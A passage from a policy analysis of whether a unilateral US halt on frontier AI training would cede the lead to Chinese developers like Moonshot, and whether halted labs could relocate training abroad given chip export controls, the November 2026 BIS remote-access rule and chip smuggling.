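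Even in the row for s = 1, the halt holds back the global frontier. If both sides normally advance at the same pace and nobody halts, after twelve months the American frontier would be twelve months further on, and the foreign developer, still six months behind, would be six months beyond the old frontier. With s = 1, the foreign developer reaches the same point if the Americans halt, because its own speed doesn't change. The halt removes only the American progress beyond that point. The most capable model in the world is then six months less advanced than it would have been, and a foreign company owns it.

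The formula leaves out several things that could change the result. It treats ability as one quantity, although Kimi K3 was near the top in web design and far from it in hacking. It models a single developer, although several might share their work or merge. It holds speed constant, but a laboratory whose models write its code may accelerate as they improve, so s could rise above 1 late in a long halt. It also ignores the possibility that halted developers may move abroad, or continue small experiments and restart ahead of where they stopped. The formula is therefore more useful for finding out which assumption a plan depends on than for predicting a date.

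### What sets the speed

A halting government can influence foreign developers' access to chips most directly, through export controls, but a country's chip supply does not reliably predict its progress. The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, yet its lead did not grow from the second half of 2025 on, which Lambert called "surprising" in a passage quoted in 4o4 AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*. He added that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores, so benchmarks may miss part of the lead. Otherwise, something must be making up for China's smaller supply of computing power.

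People usually suspect distillation. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats K3's poor hacking results as support for the accusation. The inference is reasonable, since Anthropic's filters block many answers about cyberattacks and a model trained on the remaining answers would learn less about them. But K3 could be weak at hacking for other reasons, such as a lack of suitable training tasks.

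A rough natural experiment followed when American laboratories tightened their defences against distillation and Chinese developers then released no flagship model for more than two months. Some observers took the gap as proof that Chinese developers had depended on American models. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, presents K3.1 Pro as the counterexample because Moonshot improved its model anyway. It also cites the company's claim that K3's jump came from original work on architecture, and argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the lead.

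K3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of independence than that commentary suggests. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made it by spending substantially more computing power on post-training K3. Post-training is the stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The underlying model therefore predates some of the new defences, and Moonshot could still have used any answers it had already collected from American models. But the company attributes the gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting a score, which doesn't require a stronger model to copy.

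The scope of a halt also affects distillation. If the order stops only training, the frozen American models stay in service and foreign developers can keep learning from them. If it also stops access, foreign developers immediately lose their supply of new outputs and have only those they have stored. Either way, distillation helps less as their models approach the frontier, since a model gains little from copying one that is no better than itself.

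Published research would help foreign developers for longer. A method in a public paper helps everyone who reads it, and an order that stops large training runs would not by itself stop American researchers from publishing. They might even publish more, since they would have less other work. The government could restrict publication, but that would also hold back the safety research that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

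The people in halted laboratories know things that no paper contains, especially which expensive experiments failed. A halt of a few weeks would give them little reason to leave, but during a year-long halt a well-funded foreign developer could hire some of them, and each would save it months of trial and error. Funding may also become easier to find as customers leave frozen American services. Lambert argued in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that the long-term course of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

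These estimates assume that foreign developers want to go as fast as they can, but Moonshot showed some restraint with K3.1 Pro. It launched the model while "deliberately limiting its ability to carry out cyberattacks", according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* reported that the company had removed cyberattack material from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. K3 had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement.

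That is real caution, at some commercial cost, and no American order required it. But it concerned the model's capabilities rather than the company's pace, and Moonshot still published the weights on the day it had promised, so it justifies only a slightly lower s. Beijing could lower s much further by ordering its developers to slow down, which would bring a national halt closer to a joint one.

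### Whether a lone halt backfires

Opponents of a unilateral pause argue, with some justification, that it gives the lead to less careful rivals. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) warned that some leading foreign models may have fewer guardrails than American ones. In the joint British and American test, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the comparison, but the public versions have them. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can remove any remaining safeguards.

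The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), called for careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, arguing that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She was writing about cryptography, where a discovery can be shared as a short proof or a few lines of code. Her point therefore applies more to the ideas behind frontier models than to the models themselves, which also require data centres that few countries have.

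Supporters of a halt reply that Chinese developers stay close because American ones show them what works, both through published methods and through models they can copy, and that if American developers stopped, Chinese ones would soon have nothing left to follow. The record fits this fairly well. In Raschka's comparison, leading open-weight models since 2024 have mostly arrived two to six months behind a closed model, and a country with a tenth of the world's AI computing power would find it easier to follow at that distance than to lead. But the gap could also stay steady if both groups were progressing independently at a similar rate. Moonshot's architectural work suggests that at least one Chinese developer can devise new methods itself.

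The formula helps show what the two sides disagree about. Dependence should matter little while the foreign developer is catching up, since everything it needs to learn from already exists, but a lot once it passes the frozen frontier and has to explore on its own. Suppose again that L = 6 and D = 12, and that the developer moves at normal speed up to the frontier and at quarter speed after it. It draws level after six months and gets only a month and a half past the frontier in the remaining six. If the opponents are right and it keeps its normal speed, it gets six months past.

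A halt shorter than L/s does not lose the lead on either view. If the gap is three to eight months and foreign developers continue at full speed, a three-month halt carries little risk of losing it. A twelve-month halt would preserve the lead only if foreign developers slowed down, either because they depend on the leader or because of chip controls, and the evidence for dependence is suggestive at best.

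The argument about the lead also leaves out why the government halted development. If the worry is that a model can attack hospitals, American developers can't prevent a Chinese model from acquiring the same skill by racing ahead, but they can give defenders better tools. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed systems can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Vetted defenders can use this time during a halt on training if they keep access to the dangerous model, but not if the halt shuts it off for everybody, as the June letter briefly did.

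### Foreign models inside the halting country

Foreign progress also reaches the country that halted. An American company can download Kimi K3.1 Pro today and run it on its own machines, and no order to American developers would change that. Under a long halt on training and release, the best model Americans could legally use might well be Chinese after L/s months plus the time its developer took to publish the weights. A halt meant to keep a capability out of circulation at home would stop having that effect at about that point.

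Price would not deter users from using foreign models. UK AISI estimated that one long run in its simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far. The government could forbid companies to use or host foreign weights, but according to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

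The definition of training may also leave out work done on downloaded weights. K3.1 Pro shows how much a developer can add to an existing model through post-training alone. A halted American laboratory could do the same with the published weights in California, without training a new model from scratch. An order that counts only the computing power a developer itself uses might not cover this, because Moonshot did most of the work before the download.

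## Whether halted developers could move their training abroad

The estimates so far assume that halted American developers make no progress. A developer that moved its work abroad would start at the frontier, several months ahead of its foreign rivals. If the move takes R months and the developer then works at a fraction s of its old speed, by the end of a D-month halt it will have made as much progress as it used to make in s(D − R) months. With a twelve-month halt, a four-month move and half speed, that is 0.5 × (12 − 4), or four months. Both R and s depend mainly on computing power, because most of the other things a developer needs are easy to move.

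### What would have to move

Of everything a developer would need to move abroad, model weights would take the least time. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, published by the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻. At one byte per parameter, a copy takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second line can carry in under 40 minutes. The US rule that best covers such a transfer is export classification 4E091, for unpublished weights, if the Commerce Department chose to enforce it. But a developer that serves customers from foreign data centres may already keep copies there, in which case a halt order would come too late to stop the transfer.

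Training code is smaller still. Export law can cover unpublished code, but most of it probably falls into the lowest category of control, so a company could send it to a friendly country without a licence. Training data is larger, though a petabyte would take only about nine days to send over the same line. Some Chinese developers carried their data by hand. *Chinese Tech Giants Bypass US Chip Restrictions Through Offshore AI Training Networks* describes four workers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each. US export law does not cover published text, which is a large part of what language models learn from. Privacy law and contracts would stop developers from moving some of the rest.

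Chips are much harder to move. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026), so they would have to rent from providers abroad instead of their American ones. Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, but they would need export licences for many destinations and data centers with enough power to run the chips. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) allows at least three to six months after delivery for testing and commissioning. Building a large new site takes longer, although the biggest now go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

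Little finished computing capacity abroad is likely to be vacant. Much of the new capacity in South-East Asia is already reserved in contracts of five to seven years, according to Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026). Announced capacity can also far exceed what is running. The British cloud company Nscale had contracts covering 461,000 chips at the end of August 2026, but only about 25,000 were running (EconoTimes, *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips*, 2026). A halted developer's best chance is therefore to train on capacity it already rents abroad to serve its customers. A halt that also stopped it from serving those customers would free that capacity for training. American chips stay subject to US export rules wherever they are, and BIS can attach conditions to their use when it licenses a sale.

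No American rule governs the electricity a developer would use abroad, but a host country may not have enough of it. The largest training run to date drew over 100 megawatts (Poleg, *Frontier training power draw*). Nscale wants to build a site of up to one gigawatt in Hemnes, in northern Norway, but *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026) reports that the queue for grid connections is full and somebody else would first have to drop out. A planned AI campus in the United Arab Emirates could, at full size, use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*).

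Staff could fly abroad the day after a halt, but work permits for a few hundred researchers take months in most countries, and many researchers would refuse to move. The halt would stop applying to those who left unless it also covered US persons abroad.

### Chinese training on rented chips

The best modern evidence comes from Chinese companies that could not buy the chips they wanted at home. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training had risen steadily since then, and that by November Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres (*China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, Financial Times report in The Irish Times, 2025). The companies typically leased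 space from non-Chinese owners, which was legal.

The best-documented deal is in Norway. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a loan agreement, attached to one of Nscale's US securities filings, that financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord for a customer called Spring. The Financial Times identified Spring as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary and the source of nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales. The loan dates from June 2025, two months after the H20 restriction, though negotiations may have begun earlier.

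Tan also reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, trained financial and scientific models on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that in December 2025 Tencent struck a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000 B200s. Tencent will also use 6,000 of the newer GB300s in Indonesia, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026).

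None of these deals alone would produce a frontier model quickly. Grok 4, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, which analysts use as a unit of computing power, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a B200 performs about two and a half times as many. At 40% of peak performance, ByteDance's chips at Glomfjord would need about seven years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took, and Tencent's 15,000 chips would need about thirteen months. Tan similarly concludes that INF Tech's chips could adapt a frontier model but not train a new one.

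China rents much more computing power abroad than the known deals account for. Cloud companies know the total but don't publish it, and nobody else has measured it well. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented foreign capacity makes up 23% of China's computing power in 2026. Two thirds of the rental demand goes to South-East Asia. King estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, and thinks the true figure is probably near the low end. She argues that even a modest amount could be adding more than 60% to the computing power China owns, which would put the rented share above a third.

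Construction figures give a rough check. In the Malaysian state of Johor, contracted data-centre capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to over 2,300 by the summer of 2026, according to 华尔街见闻. Chinese demand explains only part of this growth. Garcia Herrero attributes 32% of the live capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia to Chinese owners or tenants, or 63% if every unidentified tenant is Chinese. DayOne, an operator expanding in Johor, got 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters believes is ByteDance (황 (2026), in *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상*).

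The case closest to the frontier is the least certain. When Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation in July 2026, he also said it had used Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He did not say how many chips, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment.

Much of the work stayed in China. DeepSeek trained there on Nvidia chips bought before the bans. Chinese companies may not take private data out of the country, so they also trained in China when using a local client's data. Many kept the less demanding work of running finished models in China too, an arrangement the industry calls "train abroad, infer at home". Engineers mostly had no reason to leave, since they could operate the foreign machines remotely.

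That last fact limits what a US government can learn from the episode about its own developers. ByteDance was getting around a foreign government's rule, and its managers, money and engineers were in a country that did not object. OpenAI or Anthropic would be defying the government that can arrest their executives. The Chinese record is good evidence that training can run far from the people who direct it and that a rich company can rent substantial capacity within months, but it provides very little evidence about whether a company would disobey its own government.

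Advance notice of a halt could give developers time to arrange computing capacity abroad. In the days before BIS issued its November 2026 rule on remote access, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve foreign capacity, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters report summarised by Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). Moonshot was reportedly looking in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). If Congress debated a halt for six months, American developers would have those six months to sign leases.

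### Who would direct the work

The quickest way to move training abroad would be for staff in California to direct a run on machines in another country. No person or chip would have to move, and if the developer already rents the machines, work could resume within days. This is also the easiest arrangement for a halt to forbid, because everyone giving the instructions is in the United States. An order that forbids anyone in the United States to conduct, direct or pay for covered training would prevent it, but a carelessly drafted order that defines training by the location of the chips would not.

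A foreign subsidiary could instead run the training with its own staff. ByteDance's Singapore unit shows how such a company can hold the lease, but it would also need researchers. An American developer's London office might have enough skilled people to continue a run that headquarters had planned, but fewer who could design the next one. Even a halt that does not bind the subsidiary can stop the parent from sending it money, weights and advice, and few subsidiaries could pay for a frontier run by themselves. This route would take weeks if the office already had the weights and the machines. Otherwise, it would take as long as finding capacity.

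Staff who resign and found a new company abroad escape their former employer's obligations, but they cannot lawfully take the weights or unpublished code, and they need investors, machines and colleagues. Even with ample money, Elon Musk's xAI, founded in 2023, took roughly two years to release a model near the frontier. A new company would therefore matter little during a six-month halt but a great deal during an indefinite one. It would also be the hardest to stop, because trade-secret law protects the old employer's files but largely not the staff's general expertise, and a rule for US persons would not cover a French founder.

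### Encryption and stem cells

Two earlier American restrictions help to show which parts of a restricted technology move abroad and which stay. For most of the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, and companies commonly sold foreign customers versions of their software with keys weakened to 40 bits. Phil Zimmermann's email encryption program, PGP, still spread abroad soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later exported a new version openly by printing the source code in books, which the rules did not cover, and scanning the pages in Europe.

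Under US controls on encryption exports, companies moved abroad less than code did. In 1999 the American firm RSA Data Security opened an Australian subsidiary around Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two local programmers who had already written a widely used encryption library. Hiring people abroad suited the rules because Americans could need a licence to help foreigners develop strong encryption.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (Hoffman et al., 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The survey cannot show how many of those products would have been American under looser rules, and most of their makers had probably never been American. The 1990s therefore offer clear evidence that foreign rivals filled the market, but only scattered examples of companies relocating. Encryption products also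 needed only a few programmers and ordinary computers, so the comparison with frontier AI works for model weights and code but not for data centres.

The effect of the restriction on stem-cell research has been measured better. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Roger Pedersen, a prominent researcher in San Francisco, left for Cambridge that year and became the standard example of a brain drain, although he had announced his move before the policy.

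*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citation data to compare American output in stem cell research with the level expected without the limits on federal funding. Output was 35 to 40% below that level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from elite American institutions and from Americans who worked with foreign partners. Few of these scientists needed to emigrate, because a collaborator abroad could do the work that federal money would not cover.

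The 2001 US limits on federal funding for embryonic stem cell research were far milder than a halt. Private funding remained legal, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field, so scientists who wanted to continue could do so at home. A ban on AI training would give researchers more reason to leave. But collaboration with foreign laboratories is likely to be an early way around a halt in AI as well, because an American researcher who is barred from training a model can still advise a laboratory in Paris unless the order forbids it.

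### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi and Narvik

If the United States halted frontier training on 1 January 2027, OpenAI could try to continue at Stargate UAE, a site in Abu Dhabi built for its use. In *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, Epoch AI projects that the first two buildings will provide 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 253,000 H100s in December 2026. Its listing of 18 November still showed no working capacity, but the newest satellite image was a year old. The site should reach its full gigawatt, with about 2 million H100-equivalents, around January 2028.

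Grok 4 is out of date as a measure of a frontier training run. A forum post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, puts a 2026 frontier model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, about two and a half times Grok 4's total. The table uses both figures and again assumes 40% of peak speed at 16-bit precision. It includes Narvik, in northern Norway. Contractors there are building 100 megawatts of data centre capacity for Nscale, with OpenAI as the customer, and plan to finish in 2027, according to *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026). The Narvik row assumes the same computing power per megawatt as in Abu Dhabi.

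| Site | H100-equivalents | Run of 5 × 10^26 | Run of 1.3 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi, first 200 MW | 253,000 | 58 days | 150 days |
| Narvik, 100 MW | about 126,000 | 116 days | 301 days |
| Abu Dhabi, full 1 GW | 2,021,000 | 7 days | 19 days |

The first phase in Abu Dhabi is thus big enough to train a 2026 frontier model in about five months, but too small to replace OpenAI's research programme. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of them for research and training. Epoch AI found that most of this research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The Abu Dhabi buildings would supply 29% of the half used for research and training, and OpenAI has grown since. If speed were proportional to research computing, s would be 0.29 at best, and a twelve-month halt with a two-month move would yield 0.29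 × 10, or about three months of progress. That estimate may be too low, because researchers drop their least promising experiments first, so speed probably falls less than proportionally.

OpenAI would also need other people's consent. The chips probably belong to G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. In return for American chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). After making those commitments, the government is unlikely to risk its access to Nvidia's products for one tenant trying to evade a halt, particularly when G42 and Oracle are reportedly limited to 100,000 new chips a year.

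The site is also vulnerable to attack. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials now expect to spread the later phases around the country, which makes the 2028 date doubtful. G42, however, says work is going as planned.

Norway is at less risk of missile attack, and its government has made no comparable deal with Washington. But a building that opens in late 2027 would not help a developer during a six-month halt, and Nscale's site at Glomfjord was already six months behind schedule in October.

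## Using chip export and cloud access rules

American export law covers the chips in Abu Dhabi and Narvik, as well as those that Chinese developers rent in Malaysia. A government imposing a halt could use this law to withhold computing power from developers it cannot order to stop. Until November 2026, developers could easily get around the rules by renting abroad the chips they were not allowed to buy, but BIS has now restricted that too. However, officials designed these rules to slow China down, and a halt would need them to do something different.

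### How US law follows a chip abroad

Nvidia designs its AI chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and many never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule still brings them under US export law. It covers an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose major equipment is itself such a product. Every leading chip factory depends on American design software and machines, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip in the world.

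The rule also has a condition about the item's destination or recipient. For AI chips, BIS at first applied it mainly to shipments bound for China and other listed countries, then extended it to the whole world in January 2025. In November, BIS repealed most of the regulation that had introduced this worldwide scope but kept the scope itself, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as a major development. The worldwide scope lets BIS require a licence for any destination, though not every shipment needs one.

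If a Malaysian company orders 5,000 Nvidia chips from Taiwan for a data centre in Johor, BIS can require a licence for the shipment, even though it goes from one Asian country to another. If the company sells the chips to a Thai buyer two years later, the sale is a re-export. If it instead keeps the chips in Johor and starts renting them to the Hangzhou developer from the invented case, BIS can treat the new use as a transfer within Malaysia, even though no American has any part in the business by then. That transfer may need a licence too.

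The Malaysian company has reason to obey because it wants Nvidia's next chips and repairs for the ones it has. BIS can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, after which suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Such threats worked on TSMC, which stopped making chips for Huawei in 2020 after BIS extended the rule to products destined for Huawei. But in 2024 analysts found a TSMC-made part inside a Huawei AI chip, and TSMC cut off another Chinese customer, Sophgo, whose order appeared to match the part.

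On paper, the rule even covers the chips Huawei now gets from factories in China, since those factories use American machines. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break US export law. But a Chinese developer that buys from Huawei because it can't get American chips has little left to lose by ignoring the warning.

### From the 2022 controls to the 2026 guidance

BIS issued the first broad controls on AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them within the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and based them on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second,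 so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The update also required a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, so that a Chinese firm could not avoid the controls by taking delivery in Singapore.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, went much further. It required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, anywhere in the world (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, 2025). Its exceptions favoured 18 allies and partners (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). No other US measure has come so close to what a halt would need, because Washington could have refused chips to almost any large new data centre outside those countries.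 Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.

The announcement left some exporters wondering whether the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies abroad had also ended, because the Diffusion Rule had incorporated it. BIS answered a year later in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, which stated that the requirement had applied all along. But the guidance let legitimate data centres keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice". NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that nobody knew how many chips had been shipped in the meantime.

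Sales to China itself became easier that year. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved certain chips to case-by-case review, which gives applications a real chance of approval. A chip qualifies if it has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, while the B200 is well above the TPP limit. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and buyers must have checks against unauthorized remote use.

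A halting government would probably have to reverse the January policy at once, because an H200 delivered to Hangzhou is there for good.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies during the public comment period, which ends on 19 January 2027. In its announcement, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to itself. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this before. A White House that wanted chip controls to support a halt could evidently have them drafted outside the bureau and in force within days of filing.

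The main part of the rule narrows a gap that BIS itself created. The old advisory opinions that cast doubt on the order against Anthropic also allowed data centres to give remote access to customers in countries where exporting the chips themselves would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule restricts this access by regulating the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental itself, so BIS has not formally abandoned its old position.

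Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" volume of computing power (more than 12 million TPP in aggregate) to certain customers. These customers are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country on the US arms-embargo list, Country Group D:5. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will decide applications case by case. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking.

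The requirement also covers later changes in how the chips are used. If a data centre in Johor bought its chips for Malaysian banks and then starts renting them to the Hangzhou developer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Building the American chips into a foreign server doesn't avoid the requirement. Export law normally disregards small amounts of American content in a foreign product, but Morrison Foerster notes that this allowance doesn't apply here.

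Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which could block their next delivery of chips but would not by itself shut down the chips they already have. BIS also made assertions about the legality of earlier data-centre deals, so some operators may have to worry about past conduct too, although Morrison Foerster calls those assertions "contestable".

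The second part concerns Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where exporters could previously send chips without a licence. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatened import restrictions and a lower standing in the export control system for governments that tolerate evasion.

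The exemptions are wide. Companies with an American headquarters or parent need no licence for the five countries if they file the required reports, which Stan describes as monthly. The data-centre licence does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shops and social media companies show their users. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for that exemption. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, and an inspector who visits the building could not tell the two uses apart by looking at the chip.

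Factories and packaging plants must presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Some designers now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption, which makes a repeat of the Sophgo case less likely. BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the classification for unpublished model weights. A month earlier, a government that wanted to stop a halted developer from sending its weights to Norway could have revived that control. It would now need to issue a new control or send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

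### What 12 million TPP can train

Because TPP already includes the bit length, dividing 12 million by 16 gives the threshold in 16-bit operations: 750,000 trillion per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. That is the peak speed of about 760 H100s or 300 B200s. At 40% of peak, as before, that leaves 3 × 10^17 operations a second. A run of 10^25 operations then takes

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

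or about 13 months. The table compares a customer just at the threshold with two of the Chinese rentals described earlier, for runs of 10^25 and 10^26 operations and for one the size of a 2026 frontier model.

| Rented chips | Multiple of threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s | 1 | 13 months | 10.6 years | 137 years |
| 2,304 B200s (ByteDance, Glomfjord) | about 8 | 50 days | 16 months | 18 years |
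| 15,000 B200s (Tencent, Japanese provider) | about 49 | 8 days | 77 days | 2.7 years |

Training with 8-bit numbers, as some developers do, would roughly halve these times. Even then, nobody could train a frontier model from scratch below the threshold, and both real deals are far above it.

Some smaller projects could go ahead without anyone's permission. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, using about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s. A customer with 760 such chips could repeat that run in five months. It could also use them for post-training, which is how Moonshot produced K3.1 Pro.

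A developer might try to avoid the threshold by splitting a run among many data centres, each just below it. But the rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A single cloud company therefore can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's run over ten buildings on the same network. If the buildings belong to different companies, a customer that ran one training job across all of them would arguably be linking them. But each owner might see only its own part, and it would not need a licence if it didn't know about the rest.

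Splitting a training run across enough sites to stay below the threshold would be clumsy. To finish 10^26 operations in six months, a developer would need 22 sites, each just below the threshold. It would need about 275 to finish 1.3 × 10^27 in the same time. Methods exist for training one model over slow connections between distant sites, but a company that leased sites from 275 landlords would be hard to overlook.

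The rule is weaker against work that needs no connection between sites. A developer can run a hundred small experiments in a hundred places and compare the results afterwards, or serve customers from many sites, since each copy of a finished model works alone. This may be why the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to bring training home and serve users from abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). Experiments use much of a developer's research computing, so a limit that stops only large connected runs leaves a good deal of research unaffected.

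### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The November rule applies when someone sends chips to a foreign data centre or changes their use there. It appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas, because those chips stay in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced, would let BIS regulate the rental itself, wherever the chips are.

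The bill would also strengthen the legal basis for the November rule. A data-centre owner challenging the rule could cite BIS's old opinions and argue that the bureau was trying to control a service under a law about goods. Congress could settle that argument by adding one sentence to the law. The bill might also settle the dispute over Fable 5, if its final text treated a hosted model as an item to which foreigners have remote access.

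In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) still described the bill only as having passed the House, and also mentioned several Senate proposals on chips. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters will have to start again in the new Congress.

If the act became law, it would give BIS the power to impose restrictions but would not itself impose a halt. BIS would still have to decide which customers and what kinds of computing to restrict.

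### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Export licences do not restrain smugglers, who never apply for them. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central figure of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis now estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. That is equivalent to between one and two million H100s, depending on the generation of chip. A single developer with a million H100s could complete a training run of 1.3 × 10^27 operations in under six weeks. The chips are spread among many owners, however, and smuggled chips come without the manufacturer's support. Even if the true total is only half the estimate, smuggling has supplied China with more computing power than many countries own.

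Prices suggest that supply has recently tightened. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. But a high price also rewards anyone who can still deliver the chips.

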